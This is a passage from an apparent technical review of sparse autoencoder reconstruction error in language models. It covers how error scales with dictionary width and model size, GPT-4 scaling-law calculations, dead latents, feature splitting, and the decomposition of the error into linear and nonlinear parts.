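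The measurements don't include dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, or the added loss for any Gemma Scope dictionary. WikiText also isn't the text these dictionaries were trained on, which could affect the two sizes differently.

Gemma Scope 2 could offer a much longer series, because it covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But Delisle and Tan tested only the 1-billion-parameter model, so their figures can't show a trend within Gemma 3. Comparing across the two releases would be a mistake. At a middle layer, with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, the total FVU is much lower for Gemma 3 1B (12.4%) than for Gemma-2-2B (22.3%), but the errors outside the dominant direction are nearly equal, at 27.4% and 27.8%.

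### The Qwen3 suite

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but evaluated only those for the two smaller models. The sizes share one setting, 16,000 latents and a target L0 of 80, which applies to the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer. The training text came from the same collection of educational web pages, but the 4-billion-parameter model's dictionaries were trained on 7 billion tokens and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's on 5 billion.

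He and colleagues plot explained variance and added loss across layers and describe the results qualitatively. In the 1.7B model, explained variance was substantial at all three locations, except in one early attention layer where the wider dictionaries did badly. In the 4B model, it was high for the residual stream and attention outputs but notably lower for MLP outputs in the intermediate layers. He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these layers hold more complex and entangled features. Another possible reason is that the dictionary stayed the same width while the model grew.

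The three locations ranked in the same order by added loss in both models, with attention outputs worst. In Gemma 2, however, Lieberum and colleagues found that the residual stream was worst. At any of these locations, a conclusion about size from one model family may not hold for another.

Explained variance may also be a poor guide for these models. He et al. found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 in the 1.7B model hardly changed explained variance on average but generally reduced the added loss. They don't describe removing outlier activations or the dominant direction. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance at layer 7 and 99.1% at layer 18. If the smaller instruction-tuned models are similar, their explained variance scores mostly reflect that one direction.

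A better comparison within this suite should be possible, because the dictionaries for the 8B model have 65,000 latents and an L0 of 160, the same as one of the settings for the 1.7B model. However, the 8B dictionaries cover only the first nine layers, and He and colleagues haven't yet evaluated them.

### Lower errors in larger models?

In one set of published results, reconstruction error falls as the target model gets larger. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, tested existing dictionaries for three models on prompts about subjects such as months and chemical elements. For the prompts about months, the mean squared error was 471 in Pythia-70M, 58 in GPT-2 small and 44 in Gemma-2-2B.

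These numbers come from an experiment designed to test whether greater separation between clusters of the SAE's latent vectors went with better reconstruction. Sun and colleagues moved the clusters by different amounts, and the errors above are from the smallest shift. The largest shift reduced the Pythia error from 471 to 248, a far bigger change than the difference between the GPT-2 and Gemma errors.

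The errors also appear to be in raw units, which can't be compared across models until they are divided by the variance of the activations. Sun and colleagues took the dictionaries from three separate releases and did not match their sparsity or their number of latents per dimension, which was 64 for Pythia, 43 for GPT-2 and 28 for Gemma. The Pythia and GPT-2 dictionaries were for the last layer, while the Gemma one was for layer 19 of 26. Many of the prompts were only a few words long, and some were a single word, so much of the test used activations from the very start of a text, where they are least typical.

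Sun and colleagues also cite research that links larger models to stronger superposition, and they describe Pythia-70M as the model with the least superposition. If that is right, the larger models should be harder to reconstruct with the same number of active latents. The errors in their experiment depend too much on units and dictionaries to be evidence against the results from Pythia, Gemma 2 and the GPT-4 family.

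## Can a larger dictionary remove the error?

For a fixed target model, wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but each improvement takes more latents than the last. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the results from their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 128 latents active per token, it gives an FVU of about 0.34 for 131,072 latents and 0.23 for 16.8 million. At this sparsity, the formula keeps the FVU above about 0.18 however wide the dictionary is. If the fit is right, further widening could remove less than a quarter of the error that remains at 16.8 million latents.

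### Compute budget or convergence

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its width times the number of training steps, so researchers with a fixed compute budget must choose between more latents and longer training. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic researchers made this choice with scaling laws, as developers do when pretraining language models. They trained SAEs of many widths for different numbers of steps on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, and looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute. Templeton and colleagues then used the same method to plan their largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

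The loss in these laws includes the L1 penalty, so it doesn't reliably measure fidelity or sparsity alone. Anthropic reports cases in which training half as many latents for twice as long, with the same compute, changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0, the number of latents active per token, by 30%.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing k, so they only had to minimize squared error. They fitted one law to SAEs trained for the lowest error at a given compute budget, and another to SAEs trained to convergence, when the error had practically stopped falling. Both are approximately power laws once the fit includes an error floor.

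A budget law helps plan a training run, but Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs because people train SAEs for their latents rather than their reconstructions. Training to convergence shows the best reconstruction their method can achieve at each width. In practice, they would stop training somewhere between the point the budget law recommends and convergence.

Training a wider dictionary to convergence takes much more compute. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as width to the power of 0.65, so a dictionary with 128 times as many latents needs about 23 times as many tokens and 3,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to reach convergence. The formula's value of 0.23 at that width is therefore a prediction.

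### The formula for GPT-4

The convergence law gives the FVU, L, as a function of width n and sparsity k:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,a + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The fitted constants are a = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The right-hand term is the floor, which depends on k but not on n.

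For 131,072 latents and k = 128, ln n is 11.78 and ln k is 4.85. The exponent of the left-hand term is

$$-0.50 + 0.26(4.85) - 0.017(11.78) - 0.042(4.85)(11.78) = -1.84$$

and e to the power of −1.84 is 0.16. The floor's exponent is −1.32 − 0.085 × 4.85 = −1.73, which gives 0.18. Together they make an FVU of 0.34. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| k | Width | Part that width can remove | Floor | Predicted FVU |
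|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At k = 128, getting within 0.01 of the floor would take about 36 billion latents.

Each doubling of k, the number of active latents, lowers the floor by only about 6%, so halving the floor would take roughly 3,500 times as many. The formula doesn't extend that far, because it holds only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activations. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends began to bend at around k = 256. At k = 512, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and widening the dictionary had much less effect on the error.

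### How firm is the floor?

Nobody has trained a dictionary wide enough to reach the error floor. The floor is an extrapolation from how the error curves flatten over the widths researchers have tried. Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor, since an arbitrarily wide SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly. They added one to their fitted curves because the fits were substantially worse without it.

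At k = 1 the formula gives an error floor of 0.27, but an unlimited dictionary with one active latent could have no error at all, so the constant can't be a strict limit on what dictionaries can represent. Training might instead fail to find the best dictionary, or the error might still be falling too slowly to distinguish from a constant. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise and found that the error fell as width to the power of −0.04. If part of the activations behaved like this noise, making the dictionary 128 times wider would reduce the error on that part by only 18%.

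Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted the same type of law to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, which is too few to estimate a floor. Six layers have three to seven widths, and their fitted exponents depend heavily on whether the formula includes a floor. In the three layers from the 2B model, at an L0 of 50, the width exponent is between 0.12 and 0.23 without a floor and between 0.38 and 0.40 with one. With an exponent of 0.12 and no floor, each doubling of width removes 8% of the error indefinitely. With an exponent of 0.40 and a floor, each doubling removes 24% of the error above the floor, and the total error soon levels off.

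Zaher and colleagues also tested three alternatives to a constant floor, including one in which the error is the sum of two declining power laws. The constant floor scored best at five of the six layers, after a penalty for extra parameters. Based on their exponents, the floor's estimated share of the error at 16,000 latents is about a third in one of the 2B layers and nearly two thirds in another. The GPT-4 formula gives 40% for the same width and sparsity. These shares aren't strictly comparable, because Zaher and colleagues don't subtract the mean activation and leave out the tokens with the most extreme errors.

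Undertraining could inflate these floors. Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and their dictionaries with 1 million latents on 16 billion tokens. The larger dictionaries were 64 times as wide but got only four times as much data, whereas the convergence rates in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest they needed 12 to 15 times as much. If the widest dictionaries are the furthest from convergence, their errors are too high and the curve of error against width flattens too early. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the dictionary with 128,000 latents even had a higher error than the one with 16,000 at the same L0.

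Zaher and colleagues removed 19 of the 212 data points at the six layers, mostly from the two largest widths, because they didn't fit the expected shape. Removing them reduces the problem of undertraining, but one of the filters also removes points where the error starts to fall faster with width, which would be evidence against a floor. They leave open whether the floor would persist at unlimited width.

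Fits over a narrow range of widths are even less informative. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a similar law to TopK SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 latents, and the fitted constants imply a floor of about 0.08 at k = 32. But at that sparsity, when the whole dictionary is in use, the part of the error that a larger dictionary is supposed to remove hardly changes with width, so the division between that part and the floor means little.

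The GPT-4 formula may also overstate how much widening the dictionary helps at other layers. It comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. In both Gemma models, widening the dictionary helped little in the middle layers and most near that depth.

### Dead latents

A larger dictionary helps only if the new latents activate. When Gao and colleagues tested autoencoders with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated, which made the squared error substantially worse. Dead latents are unlikely to recover because the ordinary loss gives them no training signal.

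"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used two remedies for dead latents. The first was to initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent responds to inputs it can help reconstruct. The second was an additional loss, called AuxK, that trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of the input that the active latents fail to reconstruct. At each step, AuxK uses the several hundred dead latents with the highest pre-activation values. It adds about 10% to the compute needed for training.

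With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary were dead, leaving about 15.6 million live ones. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had fewer live latents, although it was twice as wide.

A low rate of dead latents at one width doesn't guarantee a low rate at another. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a new training recipe left less than 1% of latents dead, so its researchers stopped resetting dead latents during training. A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported that most of the latents in their widest dictionary were dead.

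The usual definition of a dead latent also exaggerates the problem for very wide dictionaries. A latent that responds to something found once in a billion tokens would not activate at all in 99% of 10-million-token samples, even if it worked perfectly. Some latents that researchers count as dead may only activate rarely.

### Rare concepts need more data

Wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each type. For each concept, they checked whether the dictionary had a latent for it and how often its name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance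 of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even in its largest dictionary, researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. The dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City.

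If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the data required grows in proportion to the number of latents. At 1,000 examples per concept, learning one that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens. Gao and colleagues measured slower than proportional growth in the data required, but they point out that this can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens per latent would approach zero.

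At smaller widths, reconstruction needs relatively little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with the same settings on 5 million to 500 million tokens. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, those trained on 25 million or 50 million tokens recovered almost as much loss as those trained on 500 million. The latents needed more data to stabilize. In one type of SAE, 2% of the latents after 5 million tokens closely matched those of the 500-million-token dictionary, rising to 29% after 50 million.

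The reconstruction result provides little evidence about dictionaries with millions of latents. In these tests, Ghosh and colleagues used dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, too few to give rare concepts their own. They also measured loss recovered relative to zero ablation, which can make considerable differences in added loss look small.

### Feature splitting

Some latents in a wider dictionary cover no new concepts. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a more general one from a smaller dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their 1-million-latent Claude dictionary, two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. But widening the dictionary also added new concepts. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

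Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocation. In their simplest case, every concept is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to represent it. The best dictionary of width n then covers the n most common concepts. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to

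$$i^{-(1+p)}$$

then the error from all the concepts left out falls approximately as n to the power of −p. With p = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the width halves the error. This would explain why SAE errors follow power laws.

Other concepts might take a continuous range of values, like positions on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the training loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens, with each latent covering a smaller arc. Suppose the loss on such a concept falls as m to the power of −q, where m is the number of latents assigned to it. If q is smaller than p, a wide SAE reduces its loss most by dividing common concepts more finely instead of learning rare ones. In a simulation with a single concept of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts.

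Nobody has measured p or q for the concepts in language models, so we don't know whether this happens in them. In another experiment with artificial data, the points varied in their distance from the center as well as in direction, and extra latents stopped helping early. If concepts in language models have that shape, splitting may not be a serious obstacle.

Whether a larger dictionary keeps finding more features also depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs trained on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, whose tasks limited the number of meaningful features. The number of features the SAEs found leveled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept rising at every width tested because features split.

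### Why perfect reconstruction is not the goal

Widening a dictionary at fixed k moves it closer to a lookup table, which reconstructs every activation with a single latent and explains nothing. Choosing 32 active latents from 131,072 takes about 426 bits, while choosing 32 from 16.8 million takes about 650, so the choice of latents alone can carry about 50% more information per token in the wider dictionary. Part of the wider dictionary's lower error may come from this extra capacity rather than from a better set of concepts. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare squared error between dictionaries of different widths.

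Wider dictionaries did have other benefits. In GPT-2 small, they generally had single latents that better predicted known concepts, such as the language of a text. Simple token patterns also explained their latents better, and removing one latent tended to affect fewer of the model's possible next tokens. So at the widths tested, the dictionaries had not become lookup tables.

### The cost of width

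A single SAE can be nearly as large as its target model. For Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, an SAE with about 1 million latents has 7.5 billion weights. A set of these SAEs, one for the residual stream at each of the model's 42 layers, would have 316 billion weights, about 35 times as many as the model.

Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries that wide at only three layers of each of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Even so, Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The release contains over 2,000 SAEs, counting the different sparsity levels at each location. The researchers saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk; 8 billion vectors from one location in the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. They estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them with the target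 model.

Templeton and colleagues said that spending more compute on finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features than on training the model "won't be tenable." Their judgment was about finding every feature, not about reaching a particular reconstruction error. They had no estimate of how many features the model contains, so the judgment was not based on a calculation of the compute required.

### What better methods have changed

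The clearest improvement came from replacing ReLU and the L1 penalty with TopK. Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 active latents, TopK SAEs had lower error than ReLU SAEs, and the gap grew as dictionaries got wider. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs also increased the language model's loss less when their reconstructions replaced its activations.

Later activation functions brought smaller gains. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope because it had balanced sparsity and fidelity slightly better than the alternatives in earlier tests. Reducing shrinkage also doesn't ensure that an SAE has found the right concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that when concepts are correlated, several dictionaries can still fit the activations.

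There is less evidence that newer designs lower the floor. The floor for GPT-4 comes from TopK SAEs, and the floors Zaher and colleagues estimated come from JumpReLU SAEs, so neither design has clearly eliminated it. We can't tell from these floors which design is better, because the target models, layers and training budgets also differ.

Matryoshka SAEs address feature splitting. Their training objective requires the first group of latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. This helps keep the early latents general, but the added requirements compete with the full dictionary's accuracy. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs trained to work at several values of k at once did slightly worse at the original k than ordinary TopK SAEs. Matryoshka training is therefore more likely to improve how a dictionary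 divides up concepts than to lower its reconstruction error.

Mixture-of-experts SAEs aim to reduce the compute that wide dictionaries need. They divide the latents into groups, and a small network called a router sends each activation to one or a few of them, so most of the encoder doesn't have to run. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues suggested this approach in 2024. The encoder is the right place to save compute because Gao and colleagues' specialized code for sparse latents had already made the other steps efficient. The savings would make wider dictionaries practical, but they wouldn't lower the error at a given width and k. Restricting each activation to certain groups could even raise it, since several groups might need their own copies of common latents.

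Changing the input can also lower the error at the same width and k. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, which lowered the error for Qwen-2.5-7B but made little difference for the other models they compared.

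## What does the error consist of?

A wider dictionary can only remove the error that comes from having too few latents. The error has other possible sources, which should respond differently to a wider dictionary or a larger target model:

| Possible source | If the dictionary gets wider | If the target model grows, at fixed width and L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare concepts without a latent | Error keeps falling | Error rises if the model represents more concepts |
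| Dense structure, present on most tokens | Error stays, unless a few directions hold the structure | Error rises if the structure spreads over more directions |
| Curved or multi-dimensional concepts | Error falls slowly, because common concepts absorb the new latents | Error rises if the model has more such concepts |
| Structure that is not a sum of directions | Little change | Error rises if larger models rely on it more |
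| Encoder mistakes | Little change, or a rise, because there are more latents to confuse | Depends on how much the concepts overlap |
| Noise | Error falls extremely slowly | Depends on the noise's share of the variance |

Several of these possible causes would produce the same flattening curve of error against width, so researchers have to examine the error vectors to tell which one is responsible.

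### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error is a simple function of the activation. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation x:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

Suppose an activation can contain three concepts in perpendicular directions and the dictionary has latents for only two of them. The error is the part of the activation along the third direction, which can be computed exactly by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix. Encoder mistakes are usually harder to predict with a matrix. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 reduces a strength of 0.4 to zero but leaves a strength of 3 unchanged. The errors are 0.4 and 0, so the error isn't a fixed multiple of the strength.

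The study covered 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To study the effect of width, Engels and colleagues focused on layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, where Gemma Scope's dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. They fitted each matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, leaving out the first 200 positions of each passage because they are easier.

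The matrix typically predicted about half of the variance in the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The share was lower for SAEs with wider dictionaries and for those with higher L0. Shrinkage explains little of this predictability. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but a matrix that only corrected their length would give predictions parallel to the original activation x. The actual predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x.

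The size of the error was even more predictable. A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. In Gemma 2 9B, this sum predicted the size much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents or the target model's loss did, except in the first few layers.

We would expect this if the error were mostly a sum of concepts missing from the dictionary. Suppose two missing concepts have perpendicular directions and strengths of 2 and 3. The squared length of the error is 4 when only the first concept is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. Putting weights of 2 and 3 on those directions predicts exactly these values. The prediction becomes less exact if the strengths vary or the directions overlap.

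Missing concepts can't be the whole explanation, however, because larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by the same constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well, though less well as the difference in width grew. A new latent for a rare concept reduces error only where that concept appears, so this similarity suggests that much of the error on each token comes from something that widening the SAE doesn't change.

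### The linear and nonlinear parts

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part of the error, Bx, the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. In the two middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened at fixed L0, so nearly all the improvement came from the linear part. For example, if the total FVU fell from 0.25 to 0.18 while the nonlinear part stayed at 0.125, the nonlinear share would rise from 50% to 69%. At the other layers they examined, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, but fewer SAEs were available there.

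They propose that the error has three components:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{missing concepts} + \text{dense structure} + \text{mistakes the SAE introduces}$$

On this account, the linear error consists mostly of missing concepts and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. To check this, the researchers built artificial activations from an SAE's reconstructions, so that they knew which concepts were missing. They added noise to these activations to imitate dense structure, and to the SAE's reconstructions of them to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates of the linear and nonlinear errors had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, respectively, with the amounts of noise added.

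The method didn't work as expected on sums of random directions, even without noise. It therefore depends on the real concepts in language models being arranged much like the latents in an SAE, which nobody has shown.

Engels and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,000 latents. The two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences fit the proposed account, but they are too small to show that the parts are fundamentally different.

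Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the target model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, the loss recovered was roughly proportional to the size of that part, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than its size would predict. If the nonlinear part were noise with no effect on the model's computation, restoring it should have made little difference.

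In the paper's extrapolation to very wide dictionaries, the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linearly predictable error would remain. The paper attributes this remaining error to dense structure. Like the fitted error floor, this result depends on trends continuing far beyond the widths tested.

Some of the error is also predictable from other parts of the model. Gemma Scope reconstructions of the preceding residual stream, attention output and MLP output each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20. *ReSAE* (2026) uses a similar redundancy by removing a linearly predictable component from the activations before training. In Pythia-1.4B, this lowered explained variance but preserved the model's predictions better when SAEs replaced several layers at once.

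### Text the dictionary did not cover

If the linear error includes missing concepts, an SAE trained on a narrow subject should leave less linear error on that subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tested this on clinical text with Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on such text left a smaller error than Gemma Scope SAEs, and a smaller share of it was linearly predictable. This suggests that some of the linear error in general-purpose SAEs comes from concepts that an SAE can learn when it has fewer subjects to cover.

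*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that text unlike the training data often produced larger reconstruction errors and activated more latents. The tests used an eight-layer GPT-2 model trained on children's stories and a 65,536-latent Goodfire dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B.

The error on such text can have a recognizable structure. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) found that the main directions in the errors of GPT-2 dictionaries had more variance on German and French text than on English web text. On computer code, the main direction separated indentation from fragments of variable and function names. That distinction matters to programmers but matters little in ordinary web pages, so the error here looks more like a missing concept than like noise.

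### Encoder mistakes

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder can't recover every sparse combination of concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. Suppose three concepts are stored in two numbers, with at most two concepts present at a time. The encoder computes three weighted sums of the two numbers. Whatever the weights, the possible results all lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. The encoder then applies the same activation function to each sum separately, which can't move every point on that plane to the right combination of concepts.

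The proof shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. To estimate it, Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that chooses latents separately for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the search lowered the FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination, so the encoder could be responsible for somewhat more of the error. But these results don't suggest that it causes most of it.

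A weak encoder might also do harm during training by influencing which directions the dictionary learns. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects on artificial data with known concepts. They tested SAEs on combinations of concepts that had not occurred in training. Replacing the encoder with a search for each input still fell short of ideal performance, because many of the learned directions were wrong. The same search with the true directions recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

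An older method, which alternates between searching for latents and updating the directions, learned better dictionaries when there were few concepts. With many concepts, both methods failed. This is a concern for larger target models if they represent more concepts, but the result comes from artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, but measured how well the latents classify text, not the reconstruction error.

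### Is the error like random noise?

Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain a dense component resembling Gaussian noise, which would explain why the error seems to level off. If the error consisted mostly of such noise, an SAE reconstruction should disturb the target model about as much as a random change of the same size.

In an early 2024 test on GPT-2 small, replacing residual stream activations with SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer, as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. The gap in added loss was similar. Shrinkage didn't explain these differences, and neither did errors accumulating across the passage, because they persisted when the replacement affected only one token. For attention outputs, the KL divergence ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

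The result was worrying because it suggested that SAEs make errors in the directions that most affect the model's output. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the result on about 2 million tokens but argued that random directions were a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas a random change is equally likely to point in any direction.

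Changes in two alternative directions had effects much closer to those of the SAE error. One direction was the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text, and the other was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. At layer 6, the effects were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but the match varied considerably between layers.

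SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other changes that resemble differences between real activations. This makes the errors less mysterious, and it is evidence against uniform random noise as their main source, at least in GPT-2 small. Noise that is stronger in the directions where activations vary most would be harder to rule out.

Activations also seem to have structure that a list of active latents doesn't capture. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by combining latents. Small changes to real activations have little effect on the model's output. The artificial activations lacked this stability, even when they matched some of the statistical and geometric relationships between real latents.

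### Curved features

The activations for a continuous concept lie along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues also solved their allocation model for the case where every concept is of this kind. As before, frequency falls with a concept's rank i as i to the power of −(1 + p), and the loss on a concept with m latents falls as m to the power of −q. The best dictionary assigns latents so that one more latent would be equally useful for every concept. The benefit of an extra latent is proportional to

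$$i^{-(1+p)}\, m_i^{-(1+q)}$$

and setting this equal for all concepts gives

$$m_i \propto i^{-(1+p)/(1+q)}$$

If q is smaller than p, this falls so quickly with i that the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the latents, however wide the dictionary becomes. The number of concepts with at least one latent then grows only as

$$D(n) \propto n^{(1+q)/(1+p)}$$

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the most common concept alone would take up about a third of the latents in a very wide dictionary. Making the dictionary 100 times wider would cover only 25 times as many concepts and reduce the loss by 21%. If q were larger than p, the same increase would cover about 100 times as many concepts and reduce the loss by 90%.

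The value of 0.05 for q comes from SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on points from the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. When the points' distance from the center also varied, the early plateau came at about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic because concepts can be present more or less strongly.

The value of p is even less certain. They ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by frequency of activation, and found that frequency fell as rank to the power of −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They take this to suggest that p is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + p), so these measurements would make p negative, and the problem wouldn't arise over that range.

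If many latents shared one curve, neighboring latents should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few latents with a neighbor that close in direction at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary they examined more closely, the nearest neighbor of each of these latents was dead.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and surfaces in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as colors, temperatures and days of the week. They then trained five types of SAE with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. When the concept was the year, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. The SAEs used many more latents to represent a concept than the concept has dimensions, partly because the latents' roles overlapped.

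All the SAEs in this analysis explained more than 85% of the variance. Curved concepts therefore don't prevent good reconstruction, but they can use up latents that could have represented something else. Bhalla and colleagues didn't measure how much the total error would fall if SAEs represented these concepts more efficiently.

### Dense latents

SAEs are designed on the assumption that each concept is absent from most tokens, yet some latents are active on a large share of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied these "dense" latents, which they defined as active on more than 10% of tokens, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't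 have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations and not just a quirk of training.

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense latents track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the model is about its prediction. At layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

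Once an SAE has learned a dense latent, the structure it captures is part of the reconstruction, not the error. The latent can still increase the error elsewhere, because a latent that is active on half of all tokens takes up an average of half a place per token that other latents could use. The dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B is an extreme case. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs in general a separate channel for a few dense directions.

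Such a channel wouldn't help with dense structure that needs many directions. Engels and colleagues include this kind of structure in their account of the error, but no one has isolated it in a real model.

### Evidence from more than one model size

Engels and colleagues provide the best evidence across model sizes. The error was linearly predictable in both Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the autoencoder got wider in a middle layer of each Gemma model. However, they ran the more specific tests, including measuring how each part affects the loss and replacing the encoder, only on Gemma 2 9B.

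Opposite pairs of dense latents appeared in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, but the removal experiment used only Gemma 2 2B. The comparison with random changes used only GPT-2 small. The direct search for curved concepts used only Llama 3.1 8B, while the evidence from neighboring latents came from Gemma 2 2B. The noise hypothesis has only indirect evidence at any model size.

None of these studies measured whether any source of error accounts for a larger share of the variance as the target model grows. The largest model in any of them has 9 billion parameters, so the composition of the error in models the size of GPT-4 is unknown.

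## Does the error matter in use?

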